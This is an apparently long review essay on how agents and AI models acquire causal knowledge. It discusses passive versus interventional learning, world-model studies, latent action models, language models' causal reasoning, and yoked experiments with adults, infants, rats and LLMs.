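Richens and colleagues argue more generally that transition probabilities usually don't reveal how variables that change in the same step influence each other, so coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. They add that transition probabilities do contain some causal information, but leave the question of how much to later work.

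How much of a causal model an agent must have learned depends partly on what it can do. If the robot also had a command that switched on the first lamp alone, it would predict how often the second lamp came on after that command. But to conclude that the first lamp controls the second, it would have to assume that the command affects the second lamp only through the first. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) addresses this kind of step. It begins with models that only map actions to the probabilities of outcomes, and examines which further assumptions would justify treating the actions as interventions in a causal model.

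So neither of the main theorems describes an agent that must have a full causal concept, one that covers its own acts, other agents' acts and events nobody controls. The forecaster has to understand other people's interventions, but her own forecasts don't change the weather. The robot with the lamps has to predict the results of its own acts, but may be unable to cope when somebody else intervenes. The agents that Ceriscioli and Mohan describe come closest, since they affect their environment and have to cope with changes that others make to it.

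### Having a model and using it

One can extract a causal model from an agent's policy even if the agent doesn't use that model when it decides what to do. Similarly, an engineer could calculate trains' speeds from the answers of a railway clerk who has memorised the timetable, although the clerk may never have thought about speed. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

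Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that it can refer to video generators, simulators and predictors of an action's consequences, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model.

At least the observer isn't simply reading the extracted model into the agent's behaviour. Older results in decision theory show how to assign beliefs and desires to an agent whose choices satisfy certain rules. Richens and colleagues remark that this might be possible even for an agent that acts completely at random, which needn't have learned anything. Their algorithm, by contrast, recovers the environment's true probabilities, within the stated error. An agent's choices could hardly match those probabilities so closely unless information about the environment had somehow shaped its policy.

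We can test whether an agent uses the model by giving it a new purpose. Suppose the forecaster starts to advise a farmer who loses four times as much from a storm without a warning as from a false alarm. She should now warn whenever the probability of a storm is above 0.2. If somebody sets the needle low, the probability is 0.31, so she should warn, although she rightly forecast no storm under the old scoring. A forecaster who knows the probability can make this change at once, while one who has only memorised the old switching points has enough information to work it out but may not know how.

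The case for a learned model is stronger if an agent can pursue any goal. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no agent could store a separate plan for each one. It would need a compact way of producing plans, and a usable model is an obvious candidate. But the theorem requires success only on a small set of goals, which an agent might manage with more specialised methods.

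Researchers can also look inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity represented the positions of the pieces. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in its training data. This is better evidence that a system uses a representation than extracting a model from its policy would be, because the researchers changed the representation itself and observed the effect. However, the network represented the state of the board, which is less than a model of how actions change it. Richens and colleagues also warn that such tests can be circular, because assuming that an agent will adapt consistently when researchers alter its representations is close to assuming that it has a causal model.

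An agent may also have a model that these methods miss. If the forecaster understood the weather perfectly but made mistakes in arithmetic, her regret would be too high for the theorem to apply. If she reasoned well from false beliefs, her choices would reveal those beliefs instead of the truth. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm can recover an agent's own model, right or wrong, if we assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, so the result can't be evidence that it has one.

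Even if an agent uses a causal model, it may not have acquired that model by acting. Engineers could work out how the lamps are connected and install a suitable policy in the robot. One could then extract the engineers' causal model from the robot's behaviour, although the robot had never pressed a button.

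## How much about causes can be learned from passive data?

Engineers usually train a machine on records of past events that it had no influence on, rather than giving it a finished causal model. Pearl has argued that training on such records can't produce causal knowledge. However sophisticated the system is, he argues, if it only fits the data it receives, it will learn which things go together but not what would happen if somebody intervened.

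This is right if the data contain only observations and the learner can't rely on the special assumptions that sometimes let it infer causes without experiments. But passive data can include the results of other people's experiments.

### Imitating an experimenter

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn from records of past experiments how to perform new ones. They used a simulated system of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph and new arrow strengths in each round. The agent first had five steps in which it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others responded. Then it found out which variable to maximize and chose an action.

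The agent, a neural network, was trained only to predict what an expert program would do next, using records of the expert's actions. In those records, the expert set every variable once, worked out the causal graph and took the best action.

The experiment was designed so that memorising graphs would not be enough. The training records covered 1,277 graph structures. D did not influence E in any of them, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test graphs, the best way to raise E was to set D, or to set something that affected E through D. The network also couldn't treat the letters as interchangeable, because each variable had its own input and actions.

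The agent still earned nearly the highest possible reward in the test graphs. Simple rules of thumb can also earn some reward, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those that four such rules would produce. One rule is to repeat the action that gave the best result during the experiments. Another is to find the variable that changed the target most and set it in the helpful direction. The other two rely on correlations.

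The first two rules can fail, for example, in a system where a variable's value is a weighted sum of its causes plus some noise, but a negative sum shrinks to a fifth of its size. In this example, C depends on 1.5 × A + 0.8 × B, and the noise is ignored. An experiment that sets A to −4 gives a sum of −6, so C becomes −1.2. Another sets B to 4, which makes C 3.2. Both rules then recommend setting B to 4. The best action is to set A to 4, which makes C 6, but an agent can only work this out if it knows that the system shrinks negative values. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of the four rules.

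Lampinen and colleagues explain that this kind of learning is possible because the expert's experiments follow the same routine in every system, which makes them easy to copy. Once the agent has run them, it has the information it needs to choose well. It then only has to learn how to choose a good action from the results, and the records contain many examples of that.

The training data were therefore full of recorded interventions, and the agent also had to intervene itself when the researchers tested it. In another experiment, the agent could only watch the system before choosing, in both training and testing. It did much worse, though still better than an agent that chose without watching first. So passive training taught the agent a way to find out what causes what, but the agent still had to apply it to each new system.

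The method also needed varied training data. With 428 graph structures in the training records instead of 1,277, the agent did less well on new graphs, and with 195 it did poorly. With enough variety, when the system had ten variables and a signal marked five of them as relevant, the agent learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen the expert test.

### Learning from explanations

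In a harder version, the agent saw an image of a room containing objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each game, it earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It had a magic wand that could change an object's features. For example, it could make one object square when the others were round, pick it up and see whether a reward followed. On the last trial it had no wand, and each object was unique in a different way.

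Lampinen and colleagues again trained agents on an expert's records, but also trained them to predict short explanations, such as that a choice was correct because the object was the only square one. Agents that weren't trained to predict explanations learned much less well.

Explanations could even replace experiments. In another set of records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture. Causal words from an adult had helped toddlers with the toy aeroplane in a similar way. False explanations would presumably have misled the agents, since they followed whichever feature the explanations mentioned.

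The researchers then gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. The prompt contained four example games in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could play a game in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

This success was fragile. For each condition, the researchers tried ten prompts and kept the one that worked best on games with the two familiar features. The expert in the examples also tested colour, shape and texture in a fixed order. When the expert instead stopped experimenting as soon as it had the answer, Chinchilla did far worse at games where texture mattered, probably because the examples no longer showed anyone testing texture. Current models are far more capable than Chinchilla and may not have the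 same difficulty.

### Predicting text about causal models

Chinchilla's training text is too large and varied for anyone to say exactly what it revealed about causes. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) avoided this problem by writing all the training text themselves in a small artificial language. The text described causal models with four variables. Ten numbers define each model, and each number is −1, 0 or 1. Six of them set the influence of earlier variables on later ones and four are constants, so 3¹⁰, or 59,049, models are possible.

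Some lines of text gave a model's code name, up to two interventions and the resulting values. Others gave answers to counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Suppose V2 equals V1 plus noise, and someone observes that V1 is 1 and V2 is 1.4. The noise must have been 0.4, so if V1 had been 3, V2 would have been 3.4.

For 1,000 of the models, the text included results of interventions but no counterfactual answers. The network learned only to predict the next symbol, but it answered counterfactual questions about these models with an average error of 0.016. Always guessing the average answer would have given an error of 2.237. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network combined what it had learned about each of these models with a general method of counterfactual reasoning learned from the other models.

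They also trained simple decoders to read a model's ten numbers from the network's internal activity after it had processed the code name. In the seventh of the network's twelve layers, the decoders were right 45 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the number, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The researchers then altered the activity so that a decoder read one influence as 1 instead of 0. In the example they show, the network's answers changed to fit the altered model, which suggests that the network used the representation. But they made the change in the third layer, where the decoder read that number correctly for only 40 per cent of new models, so it is less clear exactly what they changed.

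The task was easier than finding causes usually is, because influence always ran from earlier variables to later ones. A learner that had noticed this could work out the strength of each influence from observations alone. The experiment therefore shows that predicting text can produce a usable causal model, but it doesn't test whether the network could have found the direction of causation in each model.

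*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes language models trained on data in which a correlation and the true effect have opposite signs, as when a helpful drug goes mainly to the sickest patients. As the share of interventional data in training rose from 0 to 100%, the size of the models' predicted effect grew from 0.169 to 0.384, but its sign stayed wrong. The models copied the sign from observations in their prompts. In the run with the most interventional data, the sign was right early in training but wrong by the end. All six runs became about equally good at prediction, so their prediction scores did not reveal the mistake.

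### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A system that predicts very well may have learned little about why things happen. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as a planet being knocked off course.

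Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it on some of the correct forces to predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples, since force is a simple function of both.

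The model's predictions of force were poor. A search for the formula that best described them produced a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses and positions as inputs.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but even the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real boards. The networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict moves. This qualifies the earlier finding that a network trained on Othello represents the positions of the pieces.

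In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with the planets to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, it had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

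This improved the predictions, but the network still didn't become Newtonian until the researchers also limited how much of the past it could see. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration depends on the gravitational force, so a network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force. A simple decoder could recover the force from such a network with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. For a network given 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9. That network instead represented the size and shape of the ellipse, which could be decoded with an R² of 0.998.

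The network that received more points also predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy on undisturbed orbits would therefore favour Kepler's model over Newton's. This fits Woodward's remark about organisms that can only watch.

If something knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that fitted one ellipse to 100 positions would make wrong predictions until most of those positions came from the new orbit. A network that sees only two positions should recover as soon as both came after the knock. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the underlying mechanism will work in situations far outside its training data. But they obtained such a model by limiting the network to two positions, which physicists already know are enough to predict the next one. Their problem was also simpler than the one Vafa and colleagues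 studied, because the sun's pull was the same in every system.

### From watching videos to moving a robot arm

Videos are a much richer source of passive data than lists of planetary positions. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each video and having the model predict them. The model predicted its own summary of the missing parts rather than every pixel, so it could ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

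The researchers point out that these predictions don't directly account for what an agent might do. They therefore froze the video model and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The recordings included failures as well as successes. The second network learned to predict how the scene would change after each movement of the arm.

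To control a real arm, the system receives a picture of the goal. It tries out many movements in its model, picks those whose predicted result looks most like the picture, carries out the first and then plans again. The researchers tested it in two laboratories absent from the training data and ran each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

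| Task | V-JEPA 2 success rate | Octo success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. They had to find a suitable camera position by trial and error, because the model had no direct information about which way each command would move the arm.

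The system learned to control an arm without ever having moved one. Recorded interventions made up less than 0.01% of its training time, but they were what linked movements to their results. The comparison with Octo doesn't show how much the million hours of video contributed, because the two systems also differ in how they choose actions. Training on a lot of video doesn't guarantee success. Another model, Cosmos, trained on 20 million hours of video and then on recordings of the same kind of arm, but was worse at handling objects.

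### Guessing the actions in a video

Internet videos also show people making many interventions. The training videos for V-JEPA 2 included more than 130,000 hours of tutorials. But unlike the robot recordings, these videos don't come with labels for what the person did at each moment. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes this as a gap between passive prediction and control, and describes latent action models as an attempt to close it.

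A latent action model has two parts. One takes two successive video frames and produces a short code for what changed. The other takes the first frame and the code, and is trained to reconstruct the second frame. The code is too short to hold the whole second frame, so it should record only the change. If someone's actions cause most of the changes, the codes may come to stand for actions. Engineers can then train a robot on videos, using these codes in place of real commands.

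But frames also change for other reasons. Suppose the code can hold only one number, hand movements contribute a variance of 1 to the difference between frames, and an unsteady camera independently contributes a variance of 4. A code for the hand leaves an error of 4 and a code for the camera leaves an error of 1, so training will favour the camera. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear version of such models and relates it to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

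*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear models the problem arises even when the background varies less than the action. The second part of the model receives information about the second frame only through the code. Any information about the new background that improves the reconstruction must therefore be in the code, and the best-scoring code always contains some.

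They also showed the problem in an existing model trained on robot videos. They took pairs of videos in which two different robots make the same movement, and produced a code from the first robot's starting frame and the second robot's next frame. With this code, the model drew something resembling the second robot. If the code had represented only the movement, the model would have drawn the first robot in its new position. On a standard measure of image quality, the picture was 7.3 decibels worse than normal as a prediction of the first robot's next frame, but only 1.9 decibels worse as a prediction of the second's.

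Labelling the true actions in a small part of the data helps considerably, and Lee and colleagues prove that it pushes the codes to stay the same when only the background differs. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also suggests filming from several angles, to separate camera movement from changes in the scene, and using paired interventions to mark which changes the agent caused. Of these three remedies, the labels and the paired interventions restore information about actions that the videos left out.

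Even if a model identified people's movements perfectly, not every video would amount to an experiment. People tend to open umbrellas as the first drops fall, so the model would find that heavy rain often follows the opening of an umbrella. It might then predict that a robot could cause rain by opening one. The model that treated its own choice of box as if an expert had made it made the same mistake.

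### Can text show which way causation runs?

Text has an advantage over video because writers often say what they did and why, but sceptics doubt that this helps. *TRACE* (2026) argues that the statistics of text contain correlation but not causation, and that a language model's output seems causal because people who understood causes wrote its training text. On this view, a model may develop useful internal structure, but its training doesn't require it to distinguish causes from correlations.

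*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for a related claim. It starts from Corr2Cause, a test in which a model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a list of which variables are correlated. GPT-4 scored only 29.1 out of 100. A smaller model with special training reached 92.0, but models trained this way do badly when someone just renames the variables.

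Roy and Parbhoo consider systems that score an answer from a fixed set of features. Two answers with nearly the same features must then receive nearly the same score:

difference in score ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

Here δ measures how much the two answers differ, κ limits the size of the features, and B limits how heavily the system can weight them. If Bκ is 1, the scores can differ by at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and by at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. With 24 variables, the descriptions of two different graphs may share more than 99 per cent of their words, in which case the system can barely separate them.

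The theorem covers further training only if that training hardly changes the network's features. Pretraining changes them a great deal, and language models often distinguish long passages that differ in one decisive word, such as "not". Roy and Parbhoo's main example also fails to support their conclusion. They say that correlations could in principle distinguish a chain, V1 → V2 → V3, from a fork, V1 ← V2 → V3. But these graphs are Markov equivalent, like the two barometer graphs described earlier, so neither a person nor a machine could tell them apart from correlations.

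To get around this problem, the paper proposes asking a language model simpler questions, such as whether V3 would change if someone set V1. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. The paper proves that this method finds the right graph quickly if the answers are right more than half the time. With 16 candidates and answers that are right 80 per cent of the time, the formula requires only two questions, but it guarantees only a 0.36 probability of finding the right graph.

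The language model in this procedure predicts what an intervention would do, but nobody carries one out. For the chain and the fork, the listed correlations don't determine the answer, so the model can only guess. If the variables are real things such as a drug and recovery, it may well know the answer, but only because it has learned about interventions from text. The escape therefore assumes what the sceptics deny. One of the tests is also uninformative, because all 18,000 of its new questions had a negative answer. The method clearly beat specially trained models on this test, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly.

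Lampinen and colleagues reply to the sceptics that reading about an experiment doesn't turn its data into observational data. If many diaries mentioned barometers, a model that learned only which words tend to follow others would learn that storms are rarer after the writer pushed the needle down than after it fell by itself. The model would have learned a correlation between words, but some of those words describe an experiment.

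The order of a text can also provide evidence about causes. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing methods can recover a unique causal model from ordered sequences of symbols, given standard assumptions about causes. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart recover causal graphs from a single sequence, such as a record of faults in a vehicle, using models that predict the next event. This approach suits records that list events as they happen, but ordinary prose may reverse the order of events, as in "the road is wet because it rained".

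A language model may also have learned more about causes than its answers show. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a decoder could read the direction of causation from a model's internal activity even when the model's yes-or-no answers did not reflect it. Poor scores on tests like Corr2Cause are therefore weaker evidence against learning about causes from text than they seem.

A bigger limitation of text is that people don't report everything they try. Suppose 100 teams test a useless drug, and five of them find a benefit by chance. All five publish their results, but only ten of the other 95 do. A model trained on the published reports would see a benefit in a third of them, although only one in twenty of all the trials found one. Training on more reports selected in the same way would not correct the error, even if every report is honest and describes a properly randomised experiment.

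## Does a learner gain by making the interventions itself?

A team that runs its own drug trials sees the failures as well as the successes, but a reader of published reports may not. To find out what else a learner gains by acting, psychologists use a yoked design. One person acts and a partner sees the same acts and results in the same order, so the two differ only in who produced the information.

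Acting could help people learn because they choose better tests than they would otherwise have seen, or because the tests suit their own mistakes. A pupil who always gets 7 × 8 wrong gains more from practising it than from practising sums that a classmate finds hard. Authorship itself could also help, if people learn more from a result simply because they produced it. A teacher could supply good tests, including ones that suit the pupil, but not authorship. Only a gain from authorship would therefore suggest that some causal knowledge has to come from one's own interventions.

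In a yoked design, one person chooses the tests and a partner sees the same ones, so neither has the advantage of seeing better tests. But the tests still suit the person who chose them better, because that person picked them to settle their own doubts and not their partner's.

### Acting, watching and proposing

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) ran a yoked online experiment with 306 adults. Participants saw four objects and a machine that switched on when the right objects, called "nexioms", were on it. The machine needed all the nexioms at once for half the participants (the AND rule) and any one nexiom for the other half (the OR rule). Everyone had to identify the nexioms and then choose between the two rules.

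One group of 102 chose their own tests and stopped when they liked. Another 102 each watched the tests and results of one person from the first group. The remaining 102 proposed tests of their own but saw the results of another person's tests. These were the average scores under the AND rule, with 51 people in each group:

| | Identified the nexioms | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acted | 0.69 | 0.82 |
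| Watched | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposed tests but saw another person's results | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Scores were generally higher under the OR rule, and the people who acted still did best.

The gap of 0.24 between acting and watching is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If we treat the two groups as independent samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.42.

A perfect reasoner would have learned as much by watching. With four objects there are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, so 32 hypotheses, and each result rules out the same ones for both partners. But people can't keep 32 hypotheses in mind. Someone who suspects objects 1 and 2 can test them, while a partner who is watching and wondering about object 3 may not notice what the result implies. The partner also can't ask for another test. The gap could therefore come from tests that suit the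 learner, or from closer attention, even if making the interventions adds nothing in itself.

Samiei and colleagues added the group of proposers to find out whether planning tests is enough. They conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they chose. However, they do not say clearly whether the proposers knew which test had produced each result. If the proposers didn't know, the results were misleading. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the nexioms and a proposer suggests testing object 3 alone. If the matched participant tests 1 and 2 together, the machine switches on, and the proposer will think object 3 did it. The proposers' score of 0.12 is no better than guessing, since someone who guessed two of the four objects would be right one time in six, or 0.17. But anyone would learn little from results that belonged to other tests, so if the proposers were misled in this way, their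 score doesn't show whether planning tests is enough.

One could test more directly whether making the intervention matters by letting a learner choose an intervention, having somebody else carry it out, and showing the learner the true result. The reverse experiment has people carry out interventions that somebody else chose. Samiei and colleagues cite work by David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir, who found that adults learn worse when told which interventions to make. Those adults still carried out the interventions themselves, so choosing an intervention seems to matter more than performing it.

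### Infants in sticky mittens

Adults have acted on things all their lives, so studies of adults can't show whether acting is necessary to acquire the concept of cause. Babies usually begin to reach for objects and pick them up at about four to five months, according to Liu (2019). To let younger babies do this, psychologists give them Velcro mittens that stick to specially prepared toys.

*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) cites an experiment by David Rakison and Lauren Krogh (2012) with infants of four and a half months. Infants who had handled objects with Velcro "sticky mittens" later seemed to perceive causation when one object struck another and set it moving, but infants who had worn mittens without Velcro did not. The benefit did not extend to objects that looked different from the ones the infants had handled. This is fairly direct evidence that acting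 helps infants to perceive causes early. But infants with sticky mittens also had more chances to see an object move with a hand, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of acting from the effect of watching.

The psychologists Sarah Gerson and Amanda Woodward did include yoked watchers. In their test, infants see a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lose interest. The toys then swap places, and the person reaches for either the same toy in its new place or the other toy in the old place. Infants who look longer when the person reaches for the other toy seem to have noticed what the first reaches were for. Infants trained with sticky mittens looked longer, but infants who had only watched did not. Again, the effect disappeared with new toys. *Shifting goals* describes a similar result for ten-month-olds who had learned to fetch a toy with a cane.

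These experiments favour acting over watching, but they test whether infants understand what a person is trying to do, which is not quite the same as understanding causes. It is also unclear why the training works. Researchers designed the mittens to improve reaching, but van den Berg and Gredebäck find only weak evidence that they do. In five experiments, Liu and co-workers found that young infants can be sensitive to how efficient a reach is without training, although a pooled analysis found a larger effect in infants who had trained.

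Infants also perceive causation in events that involve no agent. Muentener and Carey (2010) describe evidence that by about six and a half months, infants see one object as launching another. Launching is the earliest kind of event for which there is good evidence of causal perception. *The Perception of Causality in Infancy* (Saxe and Carey, 2006) examines Michotte's claim that this perception depends only on a few features of what the infant sees. If Michotte was right, the perception doesn't draw on what the infant knows about its own actions.

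This counts against the theory that infants first understand causes only where an agent is acting. In *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, Kominsky (2022) associates this theory with Jean Piaget and others. But the evidence against it doesn't show that infants develop causal perception without acting, since most infants of that age have been picking things up for weeks. Infants also connect causes with agents. Kominsky notes that at seven to ten months, infants who see a lifeless object fly out from behind a screen expect to find a hand there.

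By the age of two, children can learn from other people's actions. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, describe an experiment in which toddlers saw a hand push a toy car into one block, which turned on a light, and into another, which did nothing. When asked to make the light come on, the toddlers used the correct block. When the car moved by itself, they didn't try to turn on the light, much like the toddlers with the toy aeroplane. It mattered to these toddlers that somebody had acted, even if it was someone else.

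### Rats and the limits of yoking

In Blaisdell and colleagues' experiment, the rats learned about the light, the tone and the food only by observing them, before the lever was in the chamber. *Causal reasoning in rats* (2006) concludes that rats can predict the result of an intervention from observation alone. If the rats' later behaviour did reflect causal reasoning, the experiment is evidence against the idea that an animal has to learn each causal relation by acting on it.

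The critics' objections point to a general weakness of yoked designs, which match the events two learners experience but not what each is doing or thinking at the time. The rats that set off the tone were always at the lever when it began, while their yoked partners could have been doing anything. Both rival explanations, that the rats at the lever were busy with it or especially keen to feed, depend on this difference. Similarly, the adults who acted saw each result just when they were wondering about it, while their partners may not have been.

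In a follow-up, *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, Leising, Wong and colleagues argued that rats treat their own actions differently from other events. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that this argument depends on rats taking a novel event to be the cause of whatever follows it. If rats don't do this, the contrast between actions and other events may not reveal anything about causes.

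### Looking for things one can control

A learner that acts has to decide what to try. Yiu and colleagues describe several signs that three-month-olds who can move a mobile by kicking are interested in more than the mobile. Infants alternate between kicking and keeping still, which lets them compare the two. In similar experiments, infants kept acting even when they had almost stopped looking at the result. They also smiled and cooed when their actions reliably produced an effect, but not when the effect came regardless of what they did.

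Yiu and colleagues suggest that infants find control itself rewarding. They connect this with empowerment, a measure from computer science of how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens. It uses the mutual information between actions A and outcomes O:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. An agent's empowerment is the highest value of I(A; O) that it can reach by varying its actions.

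They tested related ideas on 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched a narrator put stars into three machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. One machine always produced stars of the same size. In another, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. The remaining machine produced sizes at random. If someone uses the three slots equally often, the mutual information is as follows:

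| Machine | H(O) | H(O \| A) | I(A; O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size depends on the slot | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Random size | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

A learner that sought only variety might spend its time on the random machine. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because a system that seeks new information can get stuck watching static. A learner that sought empowerment would prefer the machine whose output depends on the slot.

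When asked to make an extra small star using newly added slots, 46 per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults chose the correct slot on that machine. Yiu and colleagues put chance at a third. Many participants also worked out how to make hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness with the machines. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49 per cent of children and 75 per cent of adults picked the one whose output depended on the slot. Adults also preferred it for play, but children had no clear favourite.

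The participants had learned how the machines worked by watching the narrator, so the experiment shows that people notice control, but not that they must exercise it to learn. In principle, one can calculate mutual information from a record of anyone's actions. It helps a learner that does act choose where to experiment, but it doesn't guarantee a causal relation. For the robot whose light sensor determined when it pressed a button, the lamp was lit 90 per cent of the time after pressing and 10 per cent otherwise. If the robot pressed half the time, the mutual information between pressing and the lamp's state was 0.53 bits, although the button did nothing. An agent that looks only for control will also overlook causes it can't influence, such as the moon's pull on the tides.

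### Six language models with the same machine

Samiei and colleagues also gave the nexiom task to six language models, which could choose their own tests. Each model had 24 trials under each rule and succeeded only if it identified both the nexioms and the rule.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who acted | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
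| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The experiment by Samiei and colleagues can't show whether language models gain from choosing their own interventions, because the models chose their own tests in all 288 trials and none learned from somebody else's. Samiei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models do not consistently gain from choosing. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, and all six models are older than today's best.

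GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, come closer to making the missing comparison. They used a similar game with eight objects, two of which mattered. They gave several models the same records of earlier tests, some produced by GPT-4o and others by a program that always picked the test expected to be most informative. Under the AND rule, every model, including GPT-4o itself, did better with the program's tests than with GPT-4o's.

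Under the AND rule, only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score when given the program's tests. When it chose its own tests, it was sometimes less efficient than a random agent. Its main problem was apparently finding the evidence rather than interpreting it. The other models had difficulty with both.

A language model with fixed weights calculates the probability of each possible answer from its weights and its input, so who chose the tests can matter only if it changes the input. In GX-Chen's game, the software stores the model's past tests and returns them in the prompt, so one could give another copy of the model exactly the same text. The input of a model that chose its own tests may also include its reasons for choosing them. These could well be useful, but one could copy them too.

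### Choosing tests that could go wrong

People and language models both find the AND rule harder. Samiei and colleagues attribute this partly to the rule itself, and adults did use more tests under it, averaging 9.6 compared with 6.4 under the other rule. However, the program in GX-Chen's study needed about the same number of steps for both rules.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the nexioms, and someone first tests object 1 alone. Under the OR rule the machine switches on, which leaves 10 of the 32 hypotheses. Under the AND rule it stays off, which leaves 22. If the first test instead uses objects 2, 3 and 4, 10 hypotheses remain under the AND rule and 22 under the OR rule. (These counts include the case with no nexioms, where the machine is always on under the AND rule and always off under the OR rule.) Removing one object from a full machine is therefore as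 informative under the AND rule as adding one to an empty machine is under the OR rule. On average, the adults began with single objects and moved on to pairs, which suits the OR rule.

GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model list many different hypotheses before it started, then telling it to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, models explored more efficiently and did as well under the AND rule as under the OR rule. The models still made their own interventions, but the instructions changed which ones they made.

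Another common mistake is to run only tests that one expects to succeed. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by testing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tries 10, 12, 14 will hear that it fits, but it fits both the guess and the real rule. Trying 1, 2, 10 would show that the guess is wrong. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule.

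Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found the same habit in language models. They tried two kinds of instruction that psychologists had developed for people. One was to run a test opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other was to look for two complementary rules at once. The instructions raised the average share of rules discovered from 42 to 56 per cent for the six models that reasoned before answering. For the five that answered directly, looking for two rules lowered the average from 19 to 13 per cent.

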